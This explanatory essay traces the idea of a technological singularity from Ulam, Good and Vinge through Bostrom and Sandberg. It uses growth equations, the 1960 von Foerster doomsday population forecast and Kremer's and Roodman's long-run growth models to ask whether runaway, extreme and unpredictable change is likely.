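# The technological singularity as a runaway, extreme and unpredictable transition

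## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, after which earlier models of the world no longer work. The intelligence might belong to a computer, to a network, or to people whose minds technology has improved. Most discussion concerns computers, especially the possibility that machines able to design machines would design better ones, which would then design even better ones. People who expect a singularity disagree about how fast it would happen, whether it would be good for human beings and, often without noticing, what the word means.

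The idea depends on feedback, an engineering term for when the output of a process affects the process itself. In negative feedback, a change sets off effects that reduce it. A thermostat keeps a room near one temperature by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm and on again when it cools. In positive feedback, which need not be beneficial, a change causes more change in the same direction. If a singer holds a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker, the microphone picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until within a second or so a howl fills the hall. Believers in a singularity think that machine intelligence will grow through positive feedback, with no negative feedback to restrain it.

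### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" came into the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and a pioneer of computing, had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the quickening pace of technology and of changes in how people live. He wrote that this pace gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not record which of them put it that way, or how seriously. Both would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function of complex numbers comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Nothing in the sentence suggests that either man was talking about intelligent machines.

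The role of machines in the idea came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need a job. Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

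Six years later, Good (1965) gave the most commonly quoted version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

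Good's argument is elegant, but it is not the "simple and elegant proof" that an article on Gizmodo calls it. His definition guarantees that the machine can design a better machine, but not how much better or how soon. If each new machine were only slightly better than the last and took longer to design, the series could go on forever without an explosion. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow assumes that the improvements would be large and fast enough.

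Good worried less about the explosion than about its failing to arrive. In his summary of the paper, he wrote that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess. He declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would use.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, connected von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's machines. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) interpreted von Neumann as referring to ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

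Vinge saw four routes to it. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend on better hardware. Vinge thought that networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably an easier route than AI alone, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in human beings.

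Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that the transition would run away. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and they would also work on creating smarter minds, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge called the result "a throwing-away of all the human rules" and acknowledged that he had only analogies to offer for what came afterwards. The analogy with evolution is good support for the claim that a jump in thinking speed can change a great deal. But it draws on only one jump, so it is much weaker support for the claim that each jump will bring on the next.

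Vinge also distinguished faster minds from better ones. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs much faster. His example was a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would exceed human thought roughly as human thought exceeds a dog's. It requires more than speed, since it is hard to believe that a dog's mind, run extremely fast, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life.

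Vinge remarked that many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind, which is understandable because a faster human mind would be like ours with more time. It might reach its conclusions alarmingly early, but people could have reached them too and could probably follow them. Weak superhumanity may therefore be enough for a very fast transition, but it does little to support Vinge's further claim that the world beyond the transition is unknowable, for which he needed the strong kind.

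### One word, several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea from a dozen or so writers, and Vinge answered them. The most useful comment for sorting out the vocabulary came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprint it along with several of the others. Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three different things:

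- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three. If the first two came true and the third did not, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

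Some of the three claims could turn out to be true while others are false. Bostrom's example was nanotechnology, by which he meant factories that build things molecule by molecule. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no singularity, because designing complex machines would still be extremely difficult. If superintelligence arrived without nanotechnology, he thought some of the wildest possibilities would be ruled out, but important features of the world might still change in a very short time.

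In his replies, Vinge agreed about nanotechnology and conceded more than his admirers usually notice. He wrote that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. His own notion was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much milder than throwing away all the human rules, although Vinge added that his intuition still favoured the stronger version.

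Vinge also denied that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity, and ultimately from mathematics, to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Similarly, when the equations of general relativity give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, most physicists conclude that the equations have stopped working there. Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. It has made the idea easier for critics to dismiss. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, complained some years later that people ignored the subject as "unphysical" because they took the mathematics literally.

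The novelist Damien Broderick, in a comment that More and Vita-More also reprint, passed on a list of three meanings that Sandberg had drawn up. In the *transcension*, people become something more than human, and quite unknowable, by improving themselves or by "uploading" (moving their minds into computers). The *prediction horizon* is the date after which nobody can predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange. The *inflexion point* is the point on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth is fastest and begins to slow.

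The inflexion point differs from the other meanings because it places the singularity at the moment when runaway growth stops accelerating. The Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's website, takes this definition from a list of common questions by the Extropians, a techno-optimist movement of the 1990s, who used the word for the time when technological development is at its fastest. Someone who expects an inflexion point and someone who expects Good's explosion can both say they believe in the singularity, yet they expect nearly opposite things to follow it.

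Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it is so overwhelming that discussions tend to end when someone says nobody can predict anything about such a world. He compared this to religious believers who end an inquiry by appealing to the will of God.

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Sandberg, lists nine meanings of the term. They include a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies, and a crisis that arises when a society becomes too interconnected to stay stable. Another is "infinite progress", which Sandberg notes few if any people find plausible. Sandberg thought that most usage fell into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, used almost the same grouping. In his version,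 as given by the LessWrong Wiki, the inventor Ray Kurzweil represents accelerating change, Vinge the "event horizon" and Good the intelligence explosion. The first two are hard to reconcile, because Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, the point beyond which the event horizon view holds that nobody can see.

AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, says the term "singularity" is used inconsistently and is no longer used much by people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what they should. Company leaders use it more freely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change, and it could be entirely true even if nearly all of Vinge's claims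 about the singularity are false.

### The argument and its joints

Yudkowsky gave the plainest early statement of the runaway idea in the 1998 exchange, writing that "runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". He had two loops in mind: a slow one, in which technology and intelligence improve each other, perhaps over a generation, and a fast one, in which a machine rewrites itself, which might take a fraction of a second. He added that our ordinary expectations rest on evolution, everyday-scale physics, and the way mortals bargain and compete, and that none of these would survive. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" on reading this and took that as a reason for caution. Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies have paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

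Put as steps, the argument for a runaway, extreme and unpredictable transition goes like this:

1. Progress feeds on itself. Once there are minds of greater than human intelligence, each improvement makes the next one come sooner or go further.
2. The restraints of human-scale history are absent. Slow thought, short lives, rivals of similar ability and the need for other people's cooperation no longer hold the process back.
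3. So the outcomes are extreme, and lie far outside human experience.
4. So nobody can foresee them.

Steps 1 and 2 are logically independent. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford accepted that part of humanity might take off beyond view, but maintained that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists. He had in mind breakdowns, power failures and the anger of everyone left behind. Vinge disagreed with him about step 2, replying that some of the barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Step 2 could also happen without step 1, if there were many machines that no law or rival could constrain but none could make itself smarter.

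Strong evidence for step 1 would also be some evidence for step 2, because a court or a competitor that works at human speed may be unable to restrain a process that finishes in a week. But showing that the restraints are weak does not show that there is a runaway process.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two alone. The howling microphone has runaway feedback and nobody at the controls, but it produces only a loud noise because the amplifier's output is limited. To get from runaway feedback to an extreme outcome for the world, the argument must also assume that the ceiling on intelligence, and on what intelligence can do, is far above the human level. Refuting the feedback claim would not rule out an extreme outcome, however, because a single strongly superhuman mind might transform the world without ever improving itself.

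The "so" in step 4 is the hardest to defend, because extremity and unpredictability are different properties. Anyone can foresee that a lit match in a dry barn will lead to something extreme. Next month's weather will probably be unremarkable, yet nobody can predict it. Step 4 therefore needs its own support, which might come from two places. One is Vinge's strong superhumanity, which concerns the quality of a mind rather than its rate of growth. The other is step 1, since positive feedback magnifies small differences. A pencil balanced on its point will certainly fall, but a breath of air may determine which way. Vinge used the image of an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear beforehand.

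Bostrom was willing to accept very fast progress and superintelligence but doubted unpredictability. He also noted that, in its strongest form, the claim of unpredictability implies that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, and anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

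## When does growth that feeds on itself run away, and what stops it?

The first step of the argument is that progress feeds on itself. That alone does not produce a runaway. Money in a savings account also feeds on itself, because the interest earns interest, yet no saver expects an infinite balance on a particular date. The difference lies in how strongly each gain speeds up the next, and one short equation covers the possibilities:

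dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, which might be a population, an economy or the ability of machines. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the speed at which x is growing at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace, and e measures how much feedback there is beyond ordinary compound interest. (This e has nothing to do with the number 2.718, for which mathematicians use the same letter.)

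### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

If e is −1, x drops out of the right-hand side and growth is linear, meaning x gains the same amount every year. If e is 0, growth is exponential, meaning x gains the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. If e is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the percentage rises as x grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

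Suppose k is 0.03 a year and x starts at 1. All three kinds of growth then begin at 3% a year and look much alike for a while.

| Year | Linear (e = −1) | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 66 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity before the end of year 67. Its first doubling takes 19.5 years, its second 13.8 and its third 9.8, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doubling times that shrink this way add up to a finite time, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. On the exponential curve every doubling takes 23 years, so it never reaches infinity.

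To find the date of the blow-up, divide both sides of the equation by x^(1+e) and integrate. The result is

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·k·t

where x0 is the starting size and t is the time that has passed. As x goes to infinity, the left-hand side shrinks to zero. The right-hand side falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at the time

T = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

The quantity k·x0^e is the percentage growth rate at the start. If the equation is right, today's growth rate and e are enough to calculate the date of the blow-up.

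Today's growth rate is usually easy to measure, but e is not, and the blow-up date depends heavily on it. With k at 0.03 and x0 at 1, the blow-up comes after about 83 years if e is 0.4, 67 years if it is 0.5 and 56 years if it is 0.6. Yet after the first 20 years the three curves are at 1.99, 2.04 and 2.10. An observer whose measurements are off by a few per cent could not tell them apart, so the date could fall anywhere in a 28-year range. The uncertainty is greater when feedback is weak. The blow-up is 333 years away if e is 0.1 and never comes if e is 0, so a small error in e can change whether the observer predicts a blow-up at all.

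### Benford's resistive term

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so an equation that blows up must have left something out. In the equation, Benford's "resistive term" is something subtracted from the right-hand side. With e at 0.5, it might look like this:

dx/dt = k·x^1.5 − c·x²

Let k be 0.03 as before and c be 0.003. At the start, when x is 1, the restraint is only a tenth as strong as the growth it opposes. But x² rises faster than x^1.5, so the restraint catches up. The two are equal when the square root of x is k/c, which is 10, so the extra term makes x level off at 100 instead of growing to infinity.

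To prevent the blow-up, however, the restraint must grow faster than the feedback does. If glitches and power failures destroyed a fixed percentage of x every year, the restraint would be −c·x, and with the same c it would only delay the blow-up from year 67 to year 70. Of Benford's examples, breakdowns might well destroy a fixed share of output however large the output gets. The anger of the people left behind is more promising as a restraint, since it could grow as the gap widens.

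The restraint must also be strong, because growth that eventually levels off can still be extreme for the people living through it. In this example x levels off at (k/c)², so making c ten times smaller raises the ceiling from 100 to 10,000.

Vinge, who had never expected an infinity, replied to Benford that it would be interesting to see how the resistive term would show up. Benford expected that anyone who advanced beyond our view would still need the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind. In terms of the equation, Benford thought c was large and Vinge thought it was small. Neither gave a number, and the value of c can't be derived from the equation itself.

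Vinge suggested a resistive term of his own in reply to another commentator. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's Law being the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. If the Counterpoint held, the best possible software would improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold increase in that power would improve the software by the same fixed amount. Large computing projects would keep collapsing under their own complexity, and by 2050 analysts would explain that this had been obvious all along. Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

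Vinge offered a test, which he labelled a hunch. He would bet on the Counterpoint if engineers kept building large systems by deterministic methods, but he thought the singularity more likely if the most powerful systems began to come from less predictable, more biological methods. By that test, the evidence so far favours the singularity, because engineers train today's leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule.

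### Why early data may not settle the matter

A person living on the restrained curve would have trouble knowing that growth was restrained, because the percentage growth rate keeps rising for 68 years, until x reaches 25. The unrestrained curve reaches infinity in slightly less time.

Suppose an analyst measures x very accurately in the early years, doesn't know about the restraint, and fits the simple equation to the data. The values that best match the starting growth rate and how quickly it is rising are k = 0.027 and e = 0.44. The analyst would therefore predict a blow-up in year 83.

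| Year | True curve, with restraint | Analyst's curve, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 40 | 4.25 | 4.36 |
| 60 | 13.9 | 17.5 |
| 80 | 57 | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 96 | none (blow-up in year 83) |

After 40 years the forecast is still within 3% of the truth, which is better than most economic forecasts. The analyst could point to four decades of success shortly before the forecast goes badly wrong.

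A sceptic who knew that some restraint had to exist could still learn almost nothing about the size of c from the same 40 years of data. If they guessed that growth would stop at 10, they would also be badly wrong. The analyst's forecast would be more useful than the sceptic's for a good part of the century, although its error would be larger in the end.

### The doomsday equation

Something very similar happened with human population. *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date on which the number of people would approach infinity. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students.

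Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle levels off because they compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his students suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and form larger and larger coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature. A bigger population might then be better at overcoming hazards and so grow at a higher percentage rate, which is positive feedback with e above 0.

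To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ up to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of one another. They then found the curve with the smallest squared errors:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula solves the growth equation when e is about 1.01, so the percentage growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population. Each doubling takes about half the time left before 2026.87. As t approaches that date, the denominator goes to zero and N goes to infinity.

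The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%, and von Foerster and his coauthors estimated that the date could be off by 5.5 years either way. The exact day was chosen partly for show. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which excerpts a news report from *Science*, explains that von Foerster looked near the middle of the range and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

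"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" points out that it extrapolates only 4% beyond its last observation. That is true in calendar years, but on its curve the population doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and then infinitely many times in the last 4%. The margin of 5.5 years has a similar weakness, because it measures only how precisely the data determine the date if the equation is right.

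They were amused by a hint that the formula was wrong. Run backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any astronomer's date for the beginning of the universe. They blamed this on the assumption that everyone can communicate, which is meaningless for the distant past.

### How the forecast fared

One of the demographers' objections was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This proves that the formula must eventually fail. But its doubling time does not fall below nine months until the middle of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population, but not growth to that size.

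The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Instead, the equation beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Independent*. If anything, its figures were too low. The world had 4 billion people in 1974, when the formula gave about 3.5 billion. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that it began to fall short around 1993.

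The close match at the halfway point was partly luck, because the population had been above the curve and was crossing below it. To stay on the curve in 1993, it would have had to grow by 2.9% a year, but it was growing at roughly half that rate. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth had peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The total population gave little reason to doubt the formula until the 1990s. Growth rates are noisier than totals but show a change of course first, and here they could have revealed the formula's failure a decade or two earlier.

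Hart (2026), in *News just in*, lists how long the world's population took to double: more than 300 years to go from 500 million to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion, and 48 years to reach 4 billion in 1974. On the doomsday curve, the next doubling should have taken about 27 years. It took 48 years again, a constant doubling time consistent with exponential growth, and growth has continued to slow since. Hart cites estimates that the population will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

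When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations figures cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula had given more than 25 billion for 2020 and about 200 billion for the beginning of 2026. Its margin of error does not explain the gap. Even if doomsday were due at the latest date in the range, in 2032, there should already have been about 33 billion people.

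### What stopped it

As a remedy, the paper had proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat" (later writers call it a "people-stat"), that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. It treated the choice of level as less important than finding some way to keep it constant. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the mechanism would have to cut the birth rate to about half, which meant families with slightly more than two children. The paper mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means, and described the task as extraordinarily difficult.

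According to Hart, the birth rate did fall by half, from 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the average number of children per woman fell from five to 2.2. No worldwide people-stat caused this. Some governments, most drastically China's, forced births down, but births also fell in countries that did not. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

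In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) describes a letter he found in von Foerster's papers, written in November 1960, within weeks of the forecast in *Science*. It came from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that if the law let women have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Contraception was not the only reason births later fell, but her forecast was much better than the one in *Science*. She understood that population growth depended partly on whether women could choose how many children to have, which 24 estimates of total population could not show.

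In October 2026, *Science* published a reassessment of the paper by the economist Javier Birchenall. Slashdot quotes him calling the failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The data covered nineteen centuries, but most of the growth came near the end, when medicine and sanitation had cut death rates and birth rates had not yet fallen. A gap like that can produce very fast growth for as long as it lasts.

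Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, says that its purpose was to show the hopelessness of a model that never changes and to urge people to act before they reached the planet's limits. The paper partly supports this, since the prediction in its subtitle holds only *if* population grows as it has grown. However, von Foerster presented the argument so seriously that even he became confused. MacEachern reports that he wrote a withering reply to one letter about the paper, then had to revise it in a hurry when the editors told him that the letter was a joke. Rocha is probably right about what von Foerster and his co-authors believed, but Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who uses the same method in earnest.

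### A model that must fail can fail in many ways

Some economists reject equations that blow up. Sandberg describes a paper that accepts an equation for the growth of knowledge only if knowledge neither reaches infinity nor starts from zero at a finite date. Of the equations considered here, only the one with e at exactly 0 meets both conditions. Sandberg thought this test was too strict, because a simple model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. It may describe the present and the near future accurately and then stop applying. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities in equations do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

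The population record supports half of that. The regime did change, but the change began about sixty years before the date in the equation, and it was a slowdown. Because the equation goes to infinity in November 2026, the population had to depart from its curve before then. Nobody could tell from the equation whether famine, law or smaller families would cause the departure, or whether life afterwards would be stranger or calmer than before.

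A more detailed model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, which Sandberg also reviews, leads to the same conclusion. It links population, technology and resources that can run out. Growth is hyperbolic at first and follows the same curve in every case, but what happens next depends on which limit is reached first. If resources run short, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling improves in time, hyperbolic growth continues until something else intervenes. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth remains very fast but never becomes infinite.

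Growth slowed mostly because people had fewer children as they grew richer, not because the planet was filling up, which is the kind of resistance Benford had in mind. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income per person stays at subsistence level because every gain goes into a larger population. The population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, almost exactly as in the doomsday equation. The loop broke when richer people stopped turning their gains into more children, so the wealth that ideas produced no longer led to more people having ideas.

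Believers in a singularity can reasonably answer that machines would repair the broken link. Sandberg concluded that if minds could be copied, as AI programs can, extremely rapid growth would become likely. A company that earns more from its AI systems can spend the money on running more of them, without waiting twenty years for new workers to grow up. The copies would still need chips, electricity and customers, and any of these could become the next limit on growth.

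## Has human history been held steady or has it been speeding up?

If history's restraints are about to drop away, they must have held change back until now. In many ways history does look restrained. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology improved extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed, and that many foraging peoples still used stone-age techniques when they met the modern world. Growth has been steady in some respects even in the industrial age. David Roodman (2020), an economist who studied long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. But he also thinks the first doublings of the world economy may have taken millennia, while the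 latest took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### The Malthusian limit

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described the best-known restraint in 1798. Suppose farmers with a fixed amount of land learn a technique that raises their harvests by 10%. At first everyone is 10% better off. Better-fed parents then raise more children, who share the same land, and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last. Income per person falls until the population stops growing, when people are as poor as they were before.

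A simple version of this fits in one line:

y = A / p^(1/3)

Here y is income per person, A is the level of technology and p is the population. The exponent is land's share of output. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, considers a third a generous estimate of that share. At that value, a 10% rise in A eventually leads to a 33% rise in p, which brings y back to where it started.

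The same limit also lets incomes rise when population falls. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, which left more land for each survivor, and historians think average incomes rose afterwards.

The estimates of world income that Roodman uses fit this pattern. In 1990 dollars, average income per person was $467 a year in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Kremer estimates that the population grew from 170 million to 425 million over those fifteen centuries. Average income is now above $9,000.

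Under the Malthusian limit, negative feedback held income per person steady by letting the population grow. Whenever incomes rose, the population increased until incomes fell back to their earlier level.

### More people, more ideas

Some of those extra people invent things. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and Kremer assumed that each person's chance of making one doesn't depend on the size of the population. Technology's percentage growth rate is then proportional to the population. The Malthusian limit is part of the feedback loop because it makes the population keep up with technology, so population growth is hyperbolic, with e equal to 1.

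Kremer's figures for world population do speed up over time:

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Many things besides population have increased since the Stone Age, so a rising trend can't prove that more people caused faster progress. Kremer therefore looked for regions that couldn't share ideas. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

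By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. Kremer also chose a pace of invention that matched the Old World and used it to calculate how densely populated each region should have been.

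| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. A bigger problem is that large land masses have more than just extra inventors. They also have other differences from small ones, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would also put the regions in roughly this order. Four regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Still, the ranking is probably better evidence than the long population series, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how many people were alive in 5000 BC.

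The loop between population and technology may also run backwards in the smallest places, where people may forget techniques faster than they invent them, causing the population to shrink further. Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the ability. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer thought this effect was of limited importance for the world as a whole.

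### How the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately, but populations take time to grow. If land's share of output is a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep incomes from rising. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). That rate could offset technological improvement of about 0.7% a year. Technology eventually improved faster than that, so people became richer.

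As people grew richer, they went through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, instead of having still larger families. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that advancing technology raised the demand for skills, so parents chose to have fewer children and educate each for longer. The transition let income rise above the Malthusian limit, but it also ended the link between wealth and the number of inventors.

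### The rising cost of ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that each researcher achieves much less than in the past. Gains per researcher might otherwise have made up for slowing population growth. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers. Keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half about every 13 years.

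Their estimate for the whole economy, which Roodman quotes, implies that each time productivity doubles, the same percentage growth needs nearly nine times as much research. This is negative feedback, because each idea people find makes the next one harder to find. American income kept growing at a steady rate because the number of researchers rose almost as quickly as their productivity fell. But if the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow, and no mechanism like a thermostat would bring it back up.

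Roodman argues that the rising cost of ideas does not rule out a runaway. In his model, people reinvest part of what they produce in equipment, skills, technology and a larger population. With his illustrative settings, growth still tends to explode unless each doubling of technology reduces the yield of a dollar of research to about one five-hundredth of its earlier value. When he adapted data from Bloom and his colleagues to this model, each doubling reduced the yield only to an eighth.

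Most of the wide margin between an eighth and one five-hundredth comes from assuming that a richer world produces more workers, which was true for most of history but stopped being true with the demographic transition. If the population is fixed and everything else in Roodman's formula stays the same, the threshold rises from one five-hundredth to about a third. An eighth is well below that, so growth settles down. In this model, it takes both small families and ideas that are hard to find to stop the runaway, and the world has had both since the 1960s.

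### One curve or a few jumps?

The long record can be read as a smooth curve or as a series of steps. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of world output into three ways of life, each with its own steady growth rate. The economy doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming, and it has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial age. Output grew a few hundred times over during each way of life, and each new one grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before.

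In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message announcing the work, Hanson suggested that another growth mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The paper's abstract gives a doubling time of days. Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" this, which is fair because the record contains just two changes of mode.

Roodman tried the smooth curve. He multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income to get gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The equation he fitted was, in simplified form,

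dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y + random shocks

where Y is gross world product, s is the rate at which people reinvest it, and δ allows for wear and decay. B does the same job as e in the simple growth equation. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and they feed into later growth, so a bad century can delay everything that comes after it.

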